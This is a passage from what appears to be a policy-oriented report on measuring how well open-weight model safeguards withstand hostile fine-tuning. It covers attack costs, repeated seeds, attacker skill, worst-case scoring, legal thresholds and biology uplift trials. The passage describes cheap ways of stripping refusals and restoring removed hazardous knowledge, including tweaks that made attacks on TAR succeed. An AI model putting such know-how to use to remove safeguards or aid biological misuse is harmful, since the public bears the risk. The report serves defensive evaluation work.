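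Each run used a single random seed. The researchers lengthened the attack by repeating the same data, and even three passes are limited training, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail under a longer attack. The early part of the curves is less reliable than the end because each run started with very small updates that grew over the first 337 steps. That suits a long attack, but someone planning a short one would start faster. The curves show well where the models end up, but they probably overstate the minimum training an attacker needs.

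So far, the choice of defense has mattered much more for knowledge than for refusals. Most defenses of refusals end up with similar results after fine-tuning, and the few that hold do so in models that have lost much of their ability. For knowledge, filtering can take several times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning, and suppression during training can take 20 times as much as filtering. The difference is partly due to what researchers have tested. Zloczower and colleagues studied only defenses applied to finished models, and such defenses also do badly on knowledge.

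A refusal curve also needs only one reference, the same model without the safeguard under the same attack, whereas a knowledge curve needs a second reference, a model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge.

### When a delay costs the attacker little

One model can need many times more data than another to relearn and still need little. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as the filtered one, but only about 0.01% of the text it was originally trained on. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack average about 6,200 tokens each, so 2.09 million tokens is roughly 335 papers of that length, and the filtered model's 0.10 million is about 16. If the papers are public, either set is easy to collect. Glarou and Jaggi also call these budgets small.

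O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They don't consider their own 10,000 steps a very large number. They think the likelier obstacle is good data, because assembling genuinely hazardous text takes expertise.

An attacker also has to retrain the model only once, because they can publish the new weights for others to download. Anyone who can put the missing information in the prompt doesn't need to retrain the model either.

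A standard should measure effort in terms of the resource an attacker is likely to run short of. For biology that is probably specialized text, so testers should count distinct documents as well as training steps. Going through the same 9,000 examples three times triples the steps but requires no new data. How much effort a safeguard must withstand depends on which attackers the standard is meant to stop.

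## Deciding how much attacker data, compute and effort a safeguard must survive

A durability test has to specify the attacker's data, training steps, compute budget, number of attempts and skill. Researchers usually report the data and steps but say less about the rest. This can make an attack look more demanding than it is, because compute and repeated attempts cost very little at the scale of most published tests. Good data and skill are harder to obtain, at least for some kinds of harm.

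### Data and training steps

Most papers describe an attack by its number of training steps, which is easy to misread. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of examples whose size the attacker chooses. The table compares three published attacks.

| Attack | Steps | Examples per step | Examples processed | Different examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, typical biology attack on TAR | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | about 6,000 |
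| Zloczower and colleagues, attack on refusals | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, attack on refusals | 170 | 32 | about 5,400 | 541 |

The 3,375-step attack has almost seven times as many steps as the 500-step one but processes fewer examples. With 64 examples per step, it would have taken 422 steps. Similarly, one version of the refusal attack on TAR used 16 examples per step instead of 32, which doubled the number of steps to about 340, although the model still went through the same 541 conversations ten times.

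The number of steps also doesn't reflect the size of the model or the length of the texts. With the same batch, one step on Llama-3.1-405B takes about 50 times as much computation as one step on an 8-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues estimated that six attacks on TAR, each 1,000 steps long, took between 4.4 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, nearly a sixfold difference.

Confusing training examples with training steps can change how well the whole field seems to be doing. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred *steps*. At 64 examples per step, 500 steps is 32,000 examples, so these figures might not conflict. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the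 gap look much larger. Outside testers have broken many defenses that looked strong in their developers' tests, but these numbers are a poor measure of the gap.

A standard should therefore state the data budget in tokens, giving both the total processed and the number of distinct tokens. The total largely determines how much compute an attack needs, while the number of distinct tokens matters when the attacker has to find the material.

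Data is no obstacle to removing refusals. The 541 conversations and the 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs in the table come from public collections, and the 51 examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used were enough to undo most of a model's refusals. Data for recovering hazardous knowledge may be harder to get, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. Tamirisa and colleagues tested two more attacks in biology than in chemistry or cybersecurity because they couldn't find an equally good second collection of texts for the latter two subjects. A determined attacker might search harder than researchers looking for test material, but their difficulty suggests that good data is not always easy to get.

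### What an attack costs

Tamirisa and colleagues' typical attack is a useful one to convert into money, because other researchers have used it as a benchmark. The conversion needs several assumptions:

1. **Tokens.** The attack processes 500 × 64 = 32,000 examples. The researchers cut the texts in one of their biology collections to 256 tokens. If all the examples are that long, the model processes about 8.2 million tokens.
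2. **Operations.** A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For 8 billion parameters, that makes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 8.2 × 10^6, or about 3.9 × 10^17 operations.
3. **Time.** An Nvidia H100, the processor that Qi and colleagues used, can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual for training. If the attack achieves 30% of that speed, it takes about 22 minutes.
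4. **Money.** If renting the processor costs $3 an hour, the attack costs about $1.10.

The estimated number of operations agrees fairly well with Qi and colleagues' measurement of 8.9 × 10^17 for a 1,000-step attack with the same batch size, half of which is 4.4 × 10^17. Even if the rental price or the efficiency is off by a factor of ten, the attack costs about the price of a lunch.

At the same rates, running all 26 attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' biology evaluation three times each would cost about $90. The same attack on Llama-3.1-405B would cost about $55, although the attacker would have to rent many processors at once because the model doesn't fit on one. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used 300 million tokens and took about 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only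 minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

Making a model resist an attack takes much more compute than the attack itself. TAR's training has 750 rounds, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 simulated steps, nearly 100 times the length of the attacks in the test. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks made the resistance last longer, but a developer who needed 100 steps for every step of the attacker's could not keep up with anyone who had a few thousand dollars.

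At these prices, a standard has little reason to set a small compute budget. A budget of $10,000 would pay for about 9,000 attacks like the one in the example, and most organizations capable of seriously misusing a model could afford that. If a safeguard survives only because the tester ran out of money at $100, the test hasn't shown that the safeguard is durable.

### Trying again

Fine-tuning involves chance. The same attack can fail with one random seed and succeed with another. An attacker can simply run it again.

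Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their code never shuffled the training data, so every run of the attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each of three versions of the attack five times. For two of the versions, the most harmful model from the five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

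They also repeated three attacks on TAR, using five random seeds for each. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP biology score back to about 45%. In the repeated runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, not far below the 70.5% that the model scored before TAR. The original numbers fell within the range of the five runs, so TAR's developers had apparently reported real results that happened to favor the defense.

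TAR's developers later traced part of the problem to a bug in a widely used software library. The bug overrode their chosen random seeds, so their tests used only data orderings from the model's training. After fixing it, they confirmed that the results varied at 1,000 steps but reported consistent resistance up to 500. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined had claimed resistance up to 5,000 steps.

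The arithmetic of repetition favors the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of working at least once in ten tries. A 1,000-step attack on TAR costs about $2.50 at the rates above, so ten tries would cost about $25. A tester who ran the attack only once would have an 80% chance of seeing it fail and might certify the safeguard.

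By the same formula, a few failed attacks prove little. An attack that works 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures are reasonably good evidence only that the attack works less than half the time. A tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success with an attack that works 20% of the time. After 40 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the attack works less than about 7% of the time.

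*TamperBench* allows the attacker 40 trials, more than most studies do. The trials differ in their settings as well as by chance, and an automated search uses earlier results to choose later settings. This is closer to how an attacker would work than repeating the same run 40 times, but the formula doesn't strictly apply because the attempts aren't independent.

### How skilled an attacker to assume

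Qi and colleagues also changed small details of the tests other than the seed. They replaced the TAR and RepNoise developers' custom training programs with a widely used standard one. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise ended up about as vulnerable as the undefended model. The researchers then made two small changes to the training schedule of an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed. The revised attack largely restored the model's WMDP score every time, with no extra computation.

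These changes require different amounts of skill. Using popular software takes less skill than writing a custom program, so a fairly ordinary attacker could have done better than the original testers. Qi and colleagues found the better schedule by studying how TAR interfered with fine-tuning, but they published their findings, so the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the analysis.

Skill and money are partly interchangeable. An attacker who doesn't know which settings work can have a search program try 40 of them, which would cost about $45 for attacks the size of the one above. But the program can't invent a new type of attack. Casper and colleagues list several ways of altering a model that researchers haven't yet seriously tried against tamper-resistant training, such as deleting some of the weights or merging the model with another one.

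A developer can also prepare for a known test. An early version of TAR failed against an attack that trained on two different collections of text in turn. The researchers added this attack to the ones they simulated during training, which lowered the average WMDP biology score after the attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. This was a real improvement, and other attacks became less effective too. But because developers can train against known attacks, a fixed, public list would become easier to pass over time, whether or not models became harder to misuse.

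Testers should therefore keep some of their attacks secret and have time to design new ones for the particular safeguard. Qi and colleagues recommend these tailored attacks, which are known as adaptive attacks. A standard could specify the testers' qualifications and working time, for example two specialists for four weeks, with full knowledge of how the developer built the safeguard. An attacker may have to work out the design alone, but developers often publish their methods, and secrecy is unreliable protection for a model that people will keep for years.

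As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Average and worst-case scores

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported the average result of 28 biology attacks. Twenty of them used the same collection of texts and were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning. The two attacks that used LoRA got past the safeguard, as TAR's developers had also found, but they had little effect on the average.

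Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30% on WMDP and two raise it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which makes it look as if the model has almost no hazardous knowledge, but an attacker who tries each method will end up with a model that scores 65%.

The revised TAR paper has the same weakness. It averages results across attacks, and each attack's result is already an average of three runs with different seeds. However, the researchers also report the result of each attack and acknowledge that TAR is less reliable against LoRA.

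An average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding ten slight variations of a failed attack makes the safeguard look better without changing it. If a standard uses averages at all, it should group similar attacks and count each group once.

The worst result should count when a safeguard is tested against deliberate attackers, because an attacker keeps the model that worked. The average matters more for innocent fine-tuning, since a company that adapts a model for its customers usually does so once or a few times and isn't trying to find the run that does the most damage.

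Under worst-case scoring, the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if the model has learned nothing. A model that only guesses on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions would score 25% on average, but the best of 40 independent sets of guesses would typically score nearly 30%. On the 1,273 biology questions, the best would be about 27.5%. A tester can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to pick the most successful run and the other half to score it. The undefended twin should get the same number of attempts, or the comparison will favor one of the models.

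The worst score also doesn't reveal how hard it was to reach. A model that breaks in one run out of 40 gets the same worst score as a model that breaks in all 40. *TamperBench* handles this by reporting the average across malicious attacks next to the worst result, as a sign of how much searching an attacker would have to do. A more direct measure is the attacker's expected cost:

expected cost of a success = cost of one attempt / share of attempts that succeed

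If an attempt to break a safeguard costs $2.50 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $12.50 on average. If only one in 40 succeeds, a success costs $100. For attacks this cheap, even a safeguard that works 39 times out of 40 adds very little protection. The success rate would matter much more if each attempt took a month of expert work.

### Upper limits, and what the law has said about them

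A test has to limit the attacker's data, compute and effort, since enough fine-tuning on enough data would undo any safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues used one possible upper limit, the point at which an attacker might as well train their own model.

The principle is sound, but the limit is so high that it hardly constrains a test. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 150 billion tokens, more than 18,000 times as many as in the typical attack on TAR, and training on them would cost about $20,000 at the rates above. Nobody has published a durability test close to that size.

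If the attacker's budget is set as a percentage of training compute, it grows with the model. One percent of the computation for a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost almost $3 million. A larger model doesn't give attackers more resources, so it makes more sense to set the budget as a fixed amount of money or number of operations. The budget should also take into account the attacker's alternatives. If another downloadable model has the same hazardous ability and no safeguards, an attacker has little reason to spend $20,000 removing the safeguards from this one.

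Lawmakers have set thresholds for modified models as both fixed amounts and shares. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing or enabling catastrophic harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. Below that threshold, the original developer's duty would have extended to the modified version. Qi and colleagues cite the bill as legal pressure on developers to build durable safeguards.

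The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act. Someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for an original model that the law treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other.

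Both rules determine who is responsible for a modified model, but neither sets how much tampering a safeguard must withstand. Their thresholds are also too high to be good test budgets. A single attack using a third of Llama 3 8B's training compute would cost around $670,000. Processing O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens with a trillion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. Almost every attack researchers have tried used far less compute than either threshold.

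These thresholds still matter for a standard because published tests usually fall far short of them. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for modifications costing up to $10 million, while a typical published test covers attacks costing a few dollars. Passing such a test would have given a developer evidence about only a tiny part of what the bill would have held them responsible for.

### A burglary rating for models

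The TL-15 rating for safes shows how to make a useful claim about something that a determined enough attacker can always break. Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety-testing company behind the rating, has skilled testers attack a sample of the safe. They know how it is built and may use hand tools, drills and similar equipment. The safe passes if they can't open the door or cut a hole of a specified size in it within 15 minutes of working time. Higher ratings allow more time, and some also allow cutting torches or explosives.

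A rating for a model could use the same elements, with a limit on data and computation in place of the list of tools. To use illustrative numbers, it might certify that two specialists, working for four weeks with $10,000 of computing and any biology papers they could find in public, failed to raise the model's score above the pass mark. A buyer or regulator could understand this claim much more easily than "resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning", and could decide whether the attackers they worry about are better equipped than these specialists.

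Qi and colleagues think that a defense with limited strength can still be worthwhile if its developers state the limits. A standard could give a low rating to a safeguard that survives only benign fine-tuning and a higher one to a safeguard that withstands specialists with a large budget. Graded ratings would be more informative than a single pass or fail, and they would give developers a reason to make modest improvements.

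The strongest objection is that breaking a model's safeguard once can spare everyone else the work, which isn't true of safes. A burglar who defeats one TL-15 safe still has to spend 15 minutes on the next and risk arrest again. Someone who breaks a model's safeguard can publish the altered weights for anyone to download for free. They can also publish the method, which may work on other models with the same safeguard. Casper and colleagues note that the websites that host models struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

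Ratings for models may also go out of date quickly. The TAR paper came out in August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their attacks on it that December. A rating given to TAR that summer would have been wrong by the end of the year.

A standard should base the attack budget on the best-equipped attacker who is likely to share the result, rather than on a typical attacker, because everyone else can then use that attacker's work. For refusals, that could be any hobbyist, and thousands of altered models are already in circulation. For biological weapons, the people with the expertise and money to restore a model's knowledge might prefer to keep the restored model to themselves. In that case, a safeguard that takes them months to defeat would still protect against less capable groups, at least for a time. That they would keep it private is a guess, and one published model would prove it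 wrong.

The rating is still useful despite copying, but copying changes what it measures. A safe's 15-minute rating is roughly the time each burglary takes, while a model's budget is closer to what the first break-in takes, since later attackers don't have to repeat that work. A standard that uses ratings should therefore give each one an expiry date and require new tests as attacks improve. A lower rating on a second test wouldn't affect the copies people already have, but it would warn the developer against using the same safeguard in the next model.

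## Whether proxy scores stand for real danger

Whatever the attacker's budget, testers score the tampered model on harmless questions and then draw conclusions about weapons. Those conclusions depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A written driving exam has high construct validity as a test of traffic rules and much less as a test of safe driving, although people who fail it are probably not safe drivers.

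### From a quiz score to a weapon

WMDP works in much the same way. Li and colleagues, who wrote it, presented it as a proxy and trusted low scores more than high ones. Someone who wants to conclude from a high score that a model is dangerous has to make four assumptions:

1. The model answered correctly because it knows the science, and didn't just spot a pattern in the options.
2. A model that knows the science near a hazard also knows the hazardous details, which the question writers left out on purpose.
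3. The model can use these facts to solve practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed.
4. Someone without expertise can get this help from the model, notice its mistakes and do the work in a laboratory.

Interpreting a low score takes fewer assumptions than interpreting a high one. A model that lacks even the background science probably can't help with a weapon, provided it isn't hiding what it knows and can't get the information from somewhere else.

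Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, acknowledges that a higher WMDP chemistry score doesn't by itself show that a model can help make weapons. The report describes Beam's score of 62.4% as limited. Other open-weight models scored up to 78.2%, but guessing gives 25%, and the undefended Llama model in the TAR experiments scored 47.8%. Without an established link between scores and danger, 62.4% can look high or low depending on the comparison.

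### Answering from the options alone

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the WMDP biology questions, almost twice the rate of guessing. In their tests, three language models that saw the options without the questions chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The training data for one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly ends before WMDP was published, so that model probably hadn't seen the answers.

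All three models correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed at random. The researchers classed those 405 as shortcut questions and used the other 868 as the stricter multiple-choice exam in their 10,000-step attack.

The fill-in version checks which answer the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for answer length, without showing it the options. It uses 1,076 of the questions and leaves out those that make sense only with the options in view, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer. The table compares the researchers' own models with two other open-weight models of similar size.

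| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Stricter exam | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Strictest filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| Filter with a classifier | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 89% | 65% | 46% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 70% | 87% | 61% | 50% |

The stricter exam lowers every score but hardly changes the measured effect of filtering. After correcting for guessing, the strictly filtered model kept about 54% of the unfiltered model's score on the full exam, 53% on the stricter exam, and none on the fill-in version. A tester who used only multiple choice would conclude that filtering removed about half of the knowledge, while one who used only the fill-in version would conclude that it removed all of it. Llama scores higher than Tulu on the full exam but lower on the fill-in version, so the format can also change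 which model looks more dangerous.

Some of the shortcut questions still test knowledge. If the models had relied only on the form of the options, filtering out biology shouldn't have affected their scores on these questions much, yet the gap between the unfiltered and the strictly filtered model was 24 points on them and less than 9 on the others. One shortcut question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses multiply. The correct option is the longest, but a model that knows some virology could also recognize it as true without seeing the question. Dropping such questions removes some evidence of knowledge as well as the shortcuts.

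The fill-in version also has a weakness, because a model may have learned an answer but assign a low probability to the exam's wording of it. This could partly explain why all the models score so low.

Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower. A filtered and an unfiltered model were both trained on almost 99,000 questions from another exam, excluding those with flagged biology terms, and each gained only about two points on the stricter exam.

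Tampering can also make a model better at taking tests, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented authors. When O'Brien and colleagues manipulated the filtered models' internal states, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but fill-in scores did not. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models can use hazardous material that a user supplies. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, that a non-expert would find hard, and that anyone could answer after reading the abstract. They then tested each model with and without the abstracts. With the abstracts, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

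Filtered models can still read a text and answer questions about it. This isn't a fault in the filtering, since that ability is much of what makes a language model useful and no developer would want to remove it. WMDP does not capture this risk because it measures only what a model has stored in its weights. Anyone who downloads a filtered model can connect it to a search engine without tampering with it.

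Each question came with the one abstract that contained its answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much a filtered model would help a novice who has to reconcile twenty conflicting papers.

A standard for biology should include a test in which the model runs its own searches, and should give the same test to an otherwise identical model without the safeguard. If the two models score the same with a search tool, filtering offers little protection against the misuse of public information, though it could still protect against the misuse of information that is hard to find.

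### More realistic tests

Researchers have built a series of tests, each closer to real misuse than the last. It takes fewer assumptions to infer real danger from their results than from quiz scores, but they cost more to run.

| Kind of test | Example | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | WMDP | Knowledge of facts | Using the facts |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems that specialists run into | Explaining the solution to a user |
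| Open questions | World-Class Biology | An answer in the model's own words | Whether the advice works |
| Tasks with tools | ABC-Bench | Work with many steps | Physical laboratory work |
| Trials with people | Novices with and without AI | What a user actually achieves | Getting materials, and avoiding detection |

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Random selection would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so guessing helps much less than on WMDP. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

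World-Class Biology has 96 free-response questions based on research scenarios, each with a reference explanation and grading rubric written by experts. When Reflection AI ran the test, three language models graded the answers against the rubrics by majority vote. Experts did not read every answer, so the scores have some of the same uncertainty as automatic judgments of refusals.

Tests that give a model tools measure whether it can finish a job. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives an AI agent programming tools and molecular biology tasks, such as dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory can order and reassemble. The researchers collected 175 hours of expert work for comparison and found that eight leading models matched or exceeded the experts. They also checked one task in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar benchmark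 in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data.

Cybersecurity tests can be much more realistic because the work happens on a computer. Reflection AI used 50 hacking challenges from a security company. The model gets a computer with standard security tools and succeeds only if it retrieves hidden text, so nobody has to judge the quality of its advice. A real target also has people defending it, but the remaining gap is smaller than the one between passing a biology exam and making a virus.

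### Trials with novices

The measure closest to real danger is uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines for safety research as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. A typical trial compares a group using AI and the internet with a group using only the internet.

Several of the 2025 trials were too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift and a pilot with five people per group that showed a trend in favor of AI. In another trial, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold.

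Two larger trials, published in February 2026, used AI models from about the same period and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

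Only ten people took the written exams in this trial, each working both with and without AI. The other 47 did programming tasks in one condition. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group of 77 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

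AI seemed to help with some steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks pooled together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

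So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

A reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND suggests that the need for practical skill that text can't teach explains only part of the gap between the two trials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people as having asked for the right pieces. Many of them had also asked for several others, and only 29 used the right pieces with the right method in their last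 attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

Choosing the pieces is purely computational, and the AI models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result is consistent with that, since more than half of the novices without AI completed a task the organizers had expected to be hard.

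Complete novices may also be the wrong people to test. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. An attacker would presumably choose the most qualified person available.

Even a large uplift in a trial wouldn't increase real danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Nobody can check this judgment, but it gives a rough idea of how far the forecasters think success at a laboratory task is from causing an epidemic.

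### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend more than a million dollars on computing, but can't train such a model from scratch. That budget is roughly a million times the cost of the typical attack on TAR.

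Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earns a good score. Using it to reward gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for answering unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general ability.

For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it worked on specialist problems. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's own collections, and laboratory instructions in which another model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges with a browser and a computer terminal.

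They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table gives the biology results.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
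|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory instructions | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

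Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, its gain was within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. Without hints, every model failed every exercise that simulated an attack on a whole network. The researchers estimate that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. They attribute most of the failures to poor time management and trouble using tools, which training on hacking doesn't fix.

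OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology, partly by roughly halving how much of several biology datasets it saw in its original training. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This is weak evidence against the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed flagged documents entirely.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but didn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

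gpt-oss would have failed a durability test, because training removed its refusals. OpenAI's study measured how capable the model became afterwards, and whether an attacker would be better off with it than with models already available. It also allowed the attacker to improve the model beyond its original ability, whereas a test of recovered knowledge usually treats the performance of the same model without safeguards as the upper limit. The two kinds of test can disagree. A weak model with no safeguards could pass OpenAI's test, and a very capable model whose safeguards only partly held could fail it.

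The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get further than the study's worst case. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. That bias makes the comparison a cautious test of the claim that the release added little danger.

The larger problem is the comparison with existing models. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last one, the capability available to the public can reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also considering absolute risk.

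### The same comparison in late 2026

OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss would be hard to repeat for today's leading open-weight models. It depended on gpt-oss staying below o3, a model from the first half of 2025. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution. The best open-weight model was about three months behind closed ones in December 2026, by Raschka's measurement, so if general ability is any guide, it is well past both o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

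Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on newer versions of the four SecureBio exams OpenAI had used. The human scores aren't exactly comparable, because experts usually answered only questions that matched their specialty.

| Exam | Human experts | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
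| Virology (text questions only) | 21.1% | 52.0% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | Beam, 61.0% |

On the human pathogens exam, even the lowest-scoring of the 13 models got 48.3%. These scores are for the models as their developers released them, so an attacker would start from this level.

Most of these models also had few refusals to remove. On 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should decline, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

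Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it was small and had no group working without AI.

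Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited, mainly because comparable models were already available. This is the step-by-step rise that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Beam may well add little to what attackers can already download, but that isn't reassuring when these models all beat experts on a pathogen exam.

### How scores mislead

A low score can understate a model's ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and after fine-tuning it beat the expert score of about 20%. A score can also be low because a model performs inconsistently. On a task that involved getting DNA sequences past safety screening, Beam averaged 27.9% across all attempts and 51.6% when the testers kept only the best of three attempts at each sequence.

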